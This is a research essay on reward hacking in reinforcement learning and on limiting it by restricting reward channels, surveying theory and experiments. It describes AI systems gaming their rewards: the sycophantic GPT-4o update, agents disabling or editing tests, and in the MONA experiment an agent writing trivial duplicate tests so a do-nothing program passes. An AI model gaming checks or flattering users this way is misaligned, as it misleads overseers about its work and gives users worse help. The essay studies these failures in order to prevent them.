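# Restricting what a reward signal can act on to limit reward hacking

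## How a reward changes a system, and where its effect can be restricted

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a person or program gives the action a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make actions with high rewards more likely. The rule the system uses to choose actions is called its policy, and it is now usually a neural network. In a language model, the policy turns a prompt into probabilities over possible responses.

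Designers can rarely write down what they want as a formula. The designer of a chat assistant wants true and useful answers, but no program computes usefulness, so the designer trains on a stand-in, such as a suite of tests or ratings from users or another model. The score used in training is the proxy reward. The true reward is the designer's real aim or, in an experiment, the best available measure of that aim, which the experimenter holds out from training. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the true reward. The system need not plan or intend this. An algorithm that makes high-scoring outputs more frequent will produce reward hacking wherever those outputs are not the good ones.

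The thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer is an everyday example. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which the company released on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. These clicks were a reasonable proxy for quality, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users also tend to favour agreeable answers, and it is easier for a model to agree with users than to help them. The clicks were probably not the only cause. OpenAI believes that several changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

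Most remedies for reward hacking are attempts to correct the reward with more ratings, better tests or an added penalty. The remedy examined here leaves the reward imperfect and restricts what it can act on. Following a single step of training shows where a restriction could go.

### One training step

The current policy writes several responses to one prompt, such as a question about a recurring headache. A scoring program assigns each response a proxy reward. The algorithm then computes each response's advantage, which measures how far its reward is above or below the average for that prompt. It then changes the network's parameters, the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output, so that responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Training repeats this over many thousands of prompts.

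A common method for the middle part is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. The advantage of response i is (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation, where rᵢ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64.

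Under this formula, only reward differences within a group matter, so a proxy that overrates every response to a prompt by the same amount does no harm. In the basic version, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response receives the same advantage. If the best-scoring answer about headaches contains a correct diagnosis and three paragraphs of padding, the update reinforces the padding along with the diagnosis.

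The reward often comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the pipeline described by Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers collect people's preferences between responses, train a reward model to predict them, and optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. Where a program can check the answer, as unit tests check code, developers may use that check instead of a reward model. The check is still a proxy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a checker of final answers cannot distinguish a sound derivation from a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

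Developers commonly add a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still used such a penalty in 2026.

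### How the true reward behaves as training goes on

Training on a proxy that is only somewhat wrong can eventually make a policy worse at the real objective. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained much smaller proxy models on these labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and tracked the gold score. The gold score rose with the proxy score at first, then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

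Short formulas fit the curves, with d defined as the square root of the KL divergence between the starting policy and the optimized one. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed d(α − β log d). For best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the proxy selects one, it followed d(α − βd). In both formulas, α measures how much optimizing the proxy helps at first, and β measures how fast the damage accumulates. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), after which further gains in proxy score lower the gold score. The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000 and still held when tested at n = 60,000.

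Why should the gold score fall, rather than merely lag behind? Gao and colleagues considered the simplest model of an imperfect proxy, in which the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy score wastes some effort on noise, but the true reward still increases on average. A decline therefore needs errors of another kind, ones that optimization can seek out. They also varied the KL penalty and found that it worked much like stopping early: the policy travelled less far along the same curve, and the curve itself did not improve. (They warn that this result may depend on their settings.)

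The gold model in that study was a neural network of the same family as the proxies, so the result could be an artefact, though later work makes this less likely. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on medical questions. A cheap judge model supplied the reward, and a stronger judge from another company graded the same policy every 20 steps. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. The stronger judge can also be wrong, but as Yang and colleagues argue, a fixed bias would shift its whole curve up or down and could not make its scores fall while the cheap judge's scores rise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the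 formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Adding a correction for length did not solve the problem in those methods and may have made it worse.

How far a policy can safely move depends on how much comparison data the proxy was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further doesn't increase the attainable gain and risks over-optimization. Adding data increases the gain slowly because the formula uses the logarithm of M. Taken literally, it implies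 that a developer would have to raise M to its fourth power to double the attainable gain, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

Not every proxy produces this rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that true performance can also improve steadily or decline immediately, depending on how the proxy's errors relate to the behaviour that optimization favours. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports what looks like an immediate decline. In its GRPO run on legal questions, accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 0.500 at step 15 to 0.440 at step 30 and 0.333 at step 45, while the proxy reward rose and the KL divergence stayed below 0.01. Eighty-four examples are few, but the finished model also lost 0.43 in accuracy on a larger set of 320. Limiting how far a policy can move therefore gives little protection when a small move in a bad direction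 is enough to reduce accuracy.

### Five channels

Correcting a reward means changing its values so that they agree better with the true reward, while restricting it means leaving its errors in place but blocking a way they would otherwise change behaviour. Suppose a coding agent can pass a set of tests by writing the expected outputs directly into its program. A designer could correct the reward by writing more and better tests, or restrict it by hiding the test files from the agent. Hiding the files leaves the tests as weak as before, but the agent can no longer copy the answers out of them.

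Call such a route a channel. The training step above contains five.

One place to restrict a reward's effect is the input to the scoring program. A judge that receives essays with the formatting stripped out cannot reward bullet points. This kind of restriction overlaps with correcting the reward, because deleting an input also changes the reward's values, but it requires less knowledge. A designer has to estimate how much length is worth to correct its weight, but only has to suspect that a policy will exploit length to delete it.

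A reward can also reinforce the actions that preceded it. In a variant of GRPO that scores every reasoning step, *DeepSeekMath* computes a token's advantage as the sum of the normalized rewards of its own step and all later ones. A designer can shorten that sum by limiting the optimization horizon, which is the number of later steps whose rewards can reinforce the present action. If an agent disables a failing test at step 3 and collects a reward for a clean test report at step 10, a horizon of zero prevents that reward from reinforcing the decision to disable the test. It also prevents the reward from reinforcing honest preparation at step 3. To compensate, the designer may add an approval reward, which is an overseer's forecast of how useful an action will be, made before seeing the consequences.

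A designer can also restrict which parameters the reward changes. By default, an update may change any of them. The designer can instead freeze the model's original parameters and train only an adapter, a small set of parameters added to the model. After training, the designer can inspect, weaken or remove the adapter without changing the original parameters.

Training can leave out some episodes, or complete attempts at a task. In the simplest version, a monitor (a classifier or judge) flags episodes that appear to contain reward hacking, and these are discarded before the update. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a more elaborate method that filters single moves in simulated environments. Whenever a move brings a reward that a learned reward model did not predict, the algorithm simulates a stretch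 of training with and without that experience, then scores both resulting policies with a frozen estimate of future reward. It admits the experience only if including it does not lower the score. The method needs a starting set of data free of hacking, because otherwise the estimate would have no basis for distinguishing progress from exploitation.

The last channel is the set of available actions. An agent without permission to edit the tests cannot pass by editing them. In one of the toy environments that Opryshko and colleagues use, an agent earns reward for watered tomatoes, and stepping into a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato. The safe version has no bucket. The reward still depends on how the squares look, but the agent can no longer fake their appearance.

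The KL penalty, which belongs to none of these five, limits the total distance a policy moves without distinguishing good moves from bad ones. Opryshko and colleagues therefore see a tension in such penalties between suppressing reward hacking and allowing real improvement. Restricting a channel is meant to be more selective, but whether it is depends on how the policy uses the channels that remain open.

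### When a restriction moves the problem

In this example, the designer cares only about quality, but the proxy reward equals quality + 0.5 × length + 0.4 × confidence. Three answers are available.

| Answer | Quality | Length | Confidence | Full proxy | Length removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

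Under the full proxy, the long answer B wins. The designer notices the long answers and removes length from the reward, so the confident answer C wins instead. This change stops rewarding length, as the designer intended, but it also lowers the quality of the winning answer from 0.8 to 0.7. The best answer, A, wins only after the designer removes confidence as well.

Relocation occurs when blocking one form of reward hacking increases another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) introduced the idea under a different name in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They also observed it in a real training run, where a length penalty made a language model more confident and less accurate.

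Nor does relocation depend on editing the reward. Leave the full proxy as it is and forbid long answers, which closes an action. B disappears, and of the two answers left, C scores 1.1 and A scores 1.0. Or let a monitor discard every long answer before the update. In a GRPO group consisting of A and C alone, C has an advantage of +1 and A of −1, so that the update makes the best answer less likely. (The example has only one step, so it cannot illustrate the horizon.)

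Real training leaves some probability on lower-scoring answers. With a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(reward/β). Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C a third each, for an average quality of 0.833. Compared with training on the full proxy, removing length lowers average quality when the penalty is weak and optimization is therefore harder, but raises it slightly when the penalty is strong. At β = 0.1, average quality is 0.797 with the full proxy and 0.781 without length. At β = 1, it is 0.826 with the full proxy and 0.831 without length. Removing length makes the confident answer more common in both cases, raising it from 32% to 38% of responses at β = 1.

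An experimenter who measured only length would report success in all of these cases. Measuring only true reward would miss the growth in confidence at β = 1, which becomes harmful with harder training. A check on a fixed set of answers would also fall short, because the reward gets one of the three pairs in the right order both before and after length is removed, even though the winning answer is worse afterward.

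Judging the experiments in the following sections therefore requires measuring the true reward and every known form of exploitation, including those that the restriction did not target. Lamparth and colleagues recommend much the same for edits to a reward, and insist on measuring responses from the policy after training. A restriction reduces reward hacking if the targeted exploitation falls, no other known form rises to take its place, and the true reward is at least as high as without the restriction. The last condition is needed because a restriction can also reduce exploitation by suppressing learning. In the simulated robot tasks of Opryshko and colleagues, a policy that stopped learning before it encountered the flawed reward ended with a far lower true reward than one that continued to learn under their filter.

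The test is weak because it depends on what is "known". Before the 2025 update, OpenAI had evaluated the model's behaviour and run a trial with a small number of users, and the results of both looked good. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy.

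## What has been proved about restricting a policy

A proof could cover even forms of exploitation that nobody thought to measure, if its assumptions hold. Blocking an action, freezing parameters and discarding episodes all change which policies training can reach, so the natural goal is to find a set of policies on which a flawed reward does no harm.

### When two rewards cannot disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They consider a set of policies and two rewards, such as a proxy and a true reward. Every policy has an expected return under each reward, which is the total it collects on average, usually with later rewards discounted. Write these returns as P(π) for the proxy and T(π) for the true reward. The two rewards are hackable relative to the set if it contains policies π and π′ with P(π′) > P(π)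 but T(π′) < T(π). If it contains no such policies, the rewards are unhackable, and a change of policy that raises the proxy return can never lower the true return. (It may leave the true return where it was, since the definition allows ties.)

Take four policies with these returns:

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 0 |

If only policies A, B and C are available, the proxy and true rewards are unhackable, and training on the proxy leads to C, the best policy. Adding D, which has the highest proxy return and the lowest true return, makes the rewards hackable, and training then leads to D. Removing D makes them unhackable again without changing either reward.

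This works because D becomes impossible. Making D rare would not be enough, because a policy that follows D one time in a hundred and C otherwise has a proxy return of 3.01 and a true return of 2.97, so it scores higher than C on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that such a reversal almost always exists when the set of policies includes every way of randomizing. This is because returns are linear in visit counts. A policy's visit count for a state and an action is the expected number of times it takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. The return is the sum of these visit counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. If the visit counts are treated as coordinates, each policy is a point and each reward is an arrow showing the direction in which its return rises fastest. When the arrows for the proxy and the true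 reward point in different directions, some small step raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. There is room for such a step if the set of policies contains an open set, meaning a policy together with all the policies sufficiently close to it. The set of all stochastic policies does. The exceptions are when the two rewards rank all the policies identically, which makes them equivalent, or when one of them gives every policy the same return, which makes it trivial.

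A designer cannot avoid this result by considering only good policies, even though training rarely ends at bad ones. The policies within any fixed margin of the best return also contain an open set, as do the nearly deterministic policies, so the theorem still applies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem differently, by comparing the gradients of the two returns, and extends it to errors in a learned model of the environment.

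Finite sets of policies are different because they have gaps between the points, so a reward can be slightly wrong without reversing any two policies. Skalse and colleagues show that a finite set, such as the set of all deterministic policies, allows an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. Their proof treats the true reward as a vector and rotates it gradually until two policies that it ranked differently tie. The resulting reward misses a distinction that the true reward makes, but it puts no two policies in the wrong order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects the original statement by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, a reward can only rank the policies forwards, backwards or all equal, so a proxy cannot miss some distinctions and keep others.

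Suppose the proxy gives B a return of 1, the same as A. The rewards are still unhackable if only A, B and C are available. Allowing mixtures makes them hackable, because a policy that follows A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time has a return of 1.8 on both rewards, which is higher than B's return on the proxy but lower than B's return on the true reward.

The theorem still applies after an action is deleted, because the remaining stochastic policies are all the stochastic policies of a smaller environment. Deletion gives complete safety only if the two rewards agree about everything that is left, as they do once D is deleted. Training only an adapter is less settled, because a few adjustable parameters may produce an infinite set of policies that contains no open set, and neither theorem covers such sets. Skalse and colleagues give one example of such a set that allows an interesting unhackable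 pair and one that does not, but they leave the general question open.

They also concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it treats a loss of 0.03 like a loss of 3 and counts reversals that would never arise in training. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly points out that knowing two rewards are hackable is not enough to determine whether the trained policy will be beneficial, harmful or catastrophic.

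Removing policies can never create a disagreement between two rewards, but it can still make the outcome worse, which matters for relocation. In the earlier example of three answers, the proxy reward for the confident answer had always been too high, but this did no harm until the long answer was forbidden. A restriction that leaves any reversal in place therefore does not guarantee where training will end.

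Tolerating small reversals makes some positive results possible, at least for errors of one kind. Some agents plan in a world model, a learned simulator of what follows each action. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* asks when the simulator and reality can rank two policies in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than ε. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the simulator's largest error in the probability of any event after a single action. With a discount factor γ, the effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps, and no such reversal can occur if this is at most

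H = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the horizon H is 11 steps. A simulator a hundred times more accurate extends it to 101. So a short horizon has been proved to help with wrong predictions, but a reward that is too high for a single action is too high at any horizon.

### Rewards that leave something out

Designers sometimes leave things out of a reward deliberately, hoping a narrow goal will be safe. Skalse and colleagues test this idea with the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. The two-room proxy also becomes hackable if the robot can randomize. Always cleaning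 the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time is worth 1.5 to the owner but 0.5 on the proxy, while cleaning only the attic is worth 1 on both.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses how much damage a proxy reward can do by omitting things people value, when those things compete for shared resources. Each state of the world has L attributes, which for a video recommender might include advertising revenue, content diversity and community well-being. Utility, which represents the true reward, rises with every attribute, but a constraint limits which combinations are attainable. The proxy depends on fewer than L attributes, and the system moves the world step by step towards the proxy's maximum. If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because lowering it frees resources for the attributes that the proxy includes.

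That alone need not be disastrous, but their main theorem gives two conditions under which utility falls below any given level. The first is that going far enough in any direction leads to states that are either unattainable or bad. (Formally, the attainable states with utility of at least u form a compact set for every u.) Diminishing returns typically ensure this, provided that each further unit of an attribute adds less and less utility relative to the resources it uses. The second condition is that at least one attribute omitted from the proxy can fall far enough. When both hold, neither the choice of attributes for the proxy nor the method of optimization can prevent the loss.

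A small example satisfies these conditions. Let r be revenue and w well-being, on scales where r + w can be at most 0, and let utility be 2 − e^(−r) − e^(−w). Start at r = −1 and w = 1, where utility is −1.09. A system that maximizes r alone first raises utility, which reaches 0 at r = 0 and w = 0. But the system keeps increasing r, and at r = 5 and w = −5, utility is −146. How far utility falls depends on the floor under w. If w cannot fall below −1, the process stops at r = 1 and w = −1, where utility is back to −1.09. A designer can therefore limit the damage without including well-being in the reward, by preventing the system from pushing it very low, but every omitted attribute needs such a floor.

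Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that keeping every omitted attribute fixed removes the problem completely. If the omitted attributes cannot change, and the proxy values the others as the true utility does at the starting point, then proxy and utility are equal in every state the system can reach. However, this restriction may also prevent useful changes. In the example, holding w at 1 prevents r from rising, so the system achieves nothing. They also acknowledge that it is hard to keep a system from changing a large and unknown set of attributes.

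The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. Suppose the system lowers an omitted attribute only when this lets it raise one that the proxy includes. A person can then build a proxy from the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use, let the system run briefly, and choose again. Each round raises utility as long as the system changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. If the system also keeps the omitted attributes constant during each round, a suitable choice of proxies leads to the best attainable state. But if the system might lower omitted attributes for no gain, the best worst-case strategy is to switch it off immediately. The person also has to know in every round how much each attribute matters, which is a large part of knowing the true reward.

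### Staying close to a known policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) assume only that the proxy correlates with the true reward on familiar behaviour. They fix a base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning, and call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the base policy visits. They say reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. In their traffic simulation, high average speed correlates with short commutes as long as cars drive normally. But autonomous cars trained to maximize average speed block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moves freely while the cars behind them wait indefinitely.

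Their theorem gives a lower bound on the change in true return:

(T(π) − T(base)) / σ_T ≥ (1/r) × [(P(π) − P(base)) / σ_P − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

Here T and P are returns averaged per step, and σ_T and σ_P are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. If μ(s, a) is the share of discounted time that a policy spends taking action a in state s, then χ² is the sum of (μ_π − μ_base)² / μ_base over all states and actions. Because of the division by μ_base, the same change in μ adds more to χ² for states and actions that the base policy seldom visits.

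The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. The proxy's error is then the proxy minus r times the true reward, and its variance is 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the average error by at most the error's standard deviation times √χ². Any gain in the proxy beyond that amount must come from the true reward.

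With r = 0.8, the factor √(1 − r²) is 0.6. A policy that gains one standard deviation on the proxy with χ² = 1 gains at least 0.5 standard deviations in true reward. If the same proxy gain requires χ² = 4, the bound is −0.25, which does not guarantee an improvement. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) derive a sharper bound in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* by calculating the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. Their bound is rg − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²), where g is the proxy gain in standard deviations. It equals 0.8 in the first case and −0.24 in the second.

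This is consistent with the impossibility theorem of Skalse and colleagues. The policies near a base policy generally contain an open set, so the two rewards remain hackable there. Laidlaw and colleagues prove the weaker claim that a policy with a positive bound does better than the base policy. They do not prove that every gain in the proxy along the way is harmless, or that such a policy exists.

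The KL penalty that developers already use in RLHF usually compares the action probabilities of the trained and base policies. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this is the wrong comparison for long tasks. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy in its actions but takes patients far outside the healthy glucose range. They prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can support a bound like theirs. They also object to KL divergence because it averages the logarithm of how much more frequent a behaviour has become, whereas χ² averages the ratio itself. A behaviour that becomes 1,000 times as frequent counts for about 7 in the KL average and about 1,000 in χ².

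Their experiments support the first objection more strongly than the second. In the diabetes simulation, where higher scores are better, the base policy's true return was −72.6 (in thousands). The KL penalty on actions gave −73.4, a χ² penalty on visited states and actions gave −47.6, and training directly on the true reward gave −43.4. For a chatbot that writes a single response, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing visited states, so only the choice between KL and χ² matters. χ² reached 16.94 and KL 16.81, a difference smaller than the spread between the KL runs. All these figures are for the best penalty strength tested, and a designer would need the true reward to identify it.

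The bound also requires that the new policy never do anything that the base policy never does. Liu and colleagues point out that the correlation does not limit how bad the true reward can be for actions the base policy never takes. If the base policy never edited test files, a good correlation on its behaviour is no evidence of what happens once the agent starts to edit them. An exact χ² would be infinite if the new policy edited them, which would rule out the edits, but in practice Laidlaw and colleagues have to estimate χ² with a neural network. Blocking the new action outright would be more dependable than relying on that estimate.

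### Rare responses with enormous rewards

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found a case where the KL penalty gives no protection. They write the proxy reward as the true utility plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target reward, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit. If the true utility is light-tailed, its average under these policies gets no better than under the reference policy as the KL divergence approaches zero, so the whole gain in proxy reward is error.

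Suppose, for instance, that the reference policy's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and that a new policy produces a response with a reward above one million once in 100,000 attempts but otherwise behaves like the reference policy. The average reward rises by about 15, while the KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.0003. But the χ² divergence is about 100 million, so Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty would far outweigh the gain unless the proxy were almost perfectly correlated with the true reward.

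The theorem establishes that such policies exist, but training may not find one. If the error and the utility are both light-tailed and independent of each other, the result reverses. As the KL penalty weakens, the true utility of the optimal policy then grows without limit, provided that utility itself has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues sampled tens of thousands of responses for two open models and found rewards that looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best one 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by only 0.026. These results make heavy tails less of a concern for those two models, but the guarantee for light tails may still not apply, because Kwa and colleagues think that real errors are probably not independent of utility. A bounded reward, such as pass or fail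 on a test, removes the danger of heavy tails but does not stop an agent from editing the test.

### Forbidding tasks instead of paying for results

Economists met a version of this problem in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study an employer who can measure some of a worker's tasks but not others. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they have a reason to neglect curiosity and creative thinking in favour of whatever the tests cover. For a home-building contractor whose work includes an essential part that nobody can measure, Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best linear contract is a fixed wage. Any bonus for the measured part would draw all effort away from the rest. (They assume that people will do some work without a bonus.)

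A fixed wage provides no performance incentive, but an employer can also make the desired work more attractive, without paying more for it, by forbidding a competing task. In their words, "Constraints are substitutes for performance incentives."

Suppose an hour of the employer's work produces a value of 1, of which the worker receives a share α. The worker can also spend time on a private task, which is worth 2√t after t hours. The worker keeps doing the private task until another hour of it is worth only α, which happens at t = 1/α². At α = 0.8, the worker spends about 1.6 hours on the private task and gets 2.5 from it. This is more than the 1.6 of lost output, so the employer and worker are better off in total if the employer allows the task. At α = 0.4, the worker spends 6.25 hours on it and gets 5, which is less than the 6.25 of lost output. The employer should then forbid the task,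 even though a limited amount of it would still be worthwhile.

Poor measurement leads to the second situation. If results depend heavily on luck, performance pay exposes the worker to risk, and the best α is low. Holmstrom and Milgrom expect more rules where performance is harder to measure, and suggest this is one reason bureaucracies have so many. By analogy, closing actions should help most where the proxy is worst, and it may be right to close some actions that are useful in small amounts. The analogy is loose because their result assumes an employer who knows what an hour of each task is worth and a worker who divides limited attention between tasks. If a policy can improve the measured and unmeasured parts of a task together, this reason for restricting it disappears.

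### Finding the restricted set

No method can find a useful safe set from the proxy alone. The four policies in the earlier example have proxy returns of 1, 2, 3 and 4. In a second world, where C has a true return of 0 and D has a true return of 4, the designer should remove C and keep D. The proxy is the same in both worlds, so a method that uses only the proxy must choose the same set in both. It could keep only A and B, but that set is unsafe in a third world where A is better than B. The only sets that are safe for every possible true reward are those whose policies all have the same proxy return, so training on the proxy has nothing to improve.

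The designer needs some knowledge of the true reward, which can come from people's judgements. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) optimize a policy for the proxy, collect preferences between its behaviour and that of a reference policy, and learn a correction where the proxy is too generous. In their benchmarks, this took far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. Their method corrects the reward, but the same comparisons could help a designer decide what to forbid. A restriction may need even less knowledge, because a designer can remove D knowing only that it is bad, without knowing how good A, B and C are. But someone still has to find out that D is bad when the proxy ranks it first.

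## Experiments with short-sighted training

A designer can forbid an exploit only after somebody has found it, but shortening the optimization horizon might stop undiscovered exploits, because it removes the later reward that would have reinforced them. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, presents a training method developed at Google DeepMind from this idea and tests it in three small environments.

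MONA targets reward hacking that takes several steps. Farquhar and colleagues call reward hacking multi-step if at least two steps are needed for the high return and neither is enough alone. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment. For example, an agent might disable a test now and collect a reward for a clean report later. MONA does nothing to prevent hacking within a single step, such as flattering a user in one answer.

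### The three objectives

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action at step i that maximizes the average of

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + … ,

where each r is the proxy reward at one step, γ is the discount factor, and the sum runs to the end of the episode.

A myopic, or short-sighted, objective keeps only rᵢ, so its optimization horizon is zero. To restore an incentive for useful preparation, MONA adds an approval reward and maximizes

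rᴵᵢ + rᴬᵢ .

Here rᴵ is the instantaneous reward for the step itself, and rᴬ is the approval reward, the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. In a blog post on the method, also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish between foresight that comes from the reward and foresight that comes from optimization. MONA keeps only the first. A policy can still learn a long plan, but only if each step looked promising to the overseer.

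Suppose a coding agent writes ten tests and then a program, and the proxy reward is a tenth of the overseer's quality score for the tests plus the share of the tests that the program passes. Thorough tests score 0.9 for quality and the program passes six of them, for a reward of 0.69. Trivial tests score 0.8 and the program passes all ten, for a reward of 1.08. Ordinary training therefore reinforces the trivial tests. At the first step MONA compares only 0.09 with 0.08, so it reinforces the thorough ones. That 0.01 margin comes entirely from the overseer's slight preference for thorough tests, and MONA would favour neither set if the overseer scored them equally.

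Parts of this design are older, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which take whatever action an overseer would rate most highly. Decoupled approval, which Uesato and colleagues introduced in 2020, collects feedback on an action drawn separately from the one the agent carries out, so that carrying out an action cannot corrupt the feedback on it. Path-specific objectives, which Farquhar, Carey and Everitt proposed in 2022, give an agent no credit for effects that pass through a chosen sensitive part of the world, such as a user's opinions. MONA instead gives no credit for anything that happens after the present step, except through the overseer's forecast.

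### What the agent has an incentive to control

The main theorem about MONA uses a causal influence diagram, which has a node for each action, state and reward and an arrow wherever one directly affects another. An agent has a control incentive over a variable if it could raise its return by setting that variable directly. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2021 that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive exactly when the variable lies on a directed path from the action to a reward the agent is maximizing.

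Under ordinary training, the action at step i affects the state it immediately produces and, through it, every later state in the episode. The rewards from all these states count, so the agent has a control incentive over every state and reward from step i onwards. Under MONA, only rᴵᵢ and rᴬᵢ count, and the action affects them only through the immediate state. The agent therefore has a control incentive over only that state and those two rewards.

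The proof is short because the key assumption, that approval depends on the present step and not on later ones, is already built into the diagram. Even under this assumption, the agent has an incentive to make its action look good to the overseer. The theorem also covers only what training rewards. A trained policy could still carry out a multi-step exploit by luck or because of goals it acquired some other way, and Farquhar and colleagues offer no guarantee against this.

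### An agent that writes its own tests

In the coding experiment, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from Google. In the first step, it wrote ten tests for a programming problem. A fixed copy of the same model graded each test for validity and correctness, but was not told to grade how much of the problem the tests covered. In the second step, the agent wrote a program. The proxy reward was the share of the agent's own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. The true reward came from separate, high-quality tests that were not used in training.

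Both training methods used identical rewards. They differed only in whether the reward for the program could reinforce the earlier choice of tests. (Gemini had already had so much training on similar problems that there was little left to learn, so the prompt told it to act as a bad programmer.)

Farquhar and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds. Ordinary training reached a higher proxy reward, but MONA reduced the targeted exploit and scored higher on the held-out tests, which measured the true reward. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained agent was typically writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, its test used a list that was already in order, and its program returned the input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function.

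In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) asked Lindner, one of MONA's developers, why the method produced good tests at all. A grader that looked only at correctness would score a trivial but correct test as highly as a thorough one. Lindner replied that the grader probably favoured more thorough tests even though its instructions mentioned only correctness, and that the starting model had little tendency to write trivial tests. The team had not tried a grader that rewarded correctness alone. Lindner considers the imperfect grader realistic, since a person who failed to spot the scheme would still find ten identical tests odd. However, the result depends on an overseer who has at least a slight preference for good tests.

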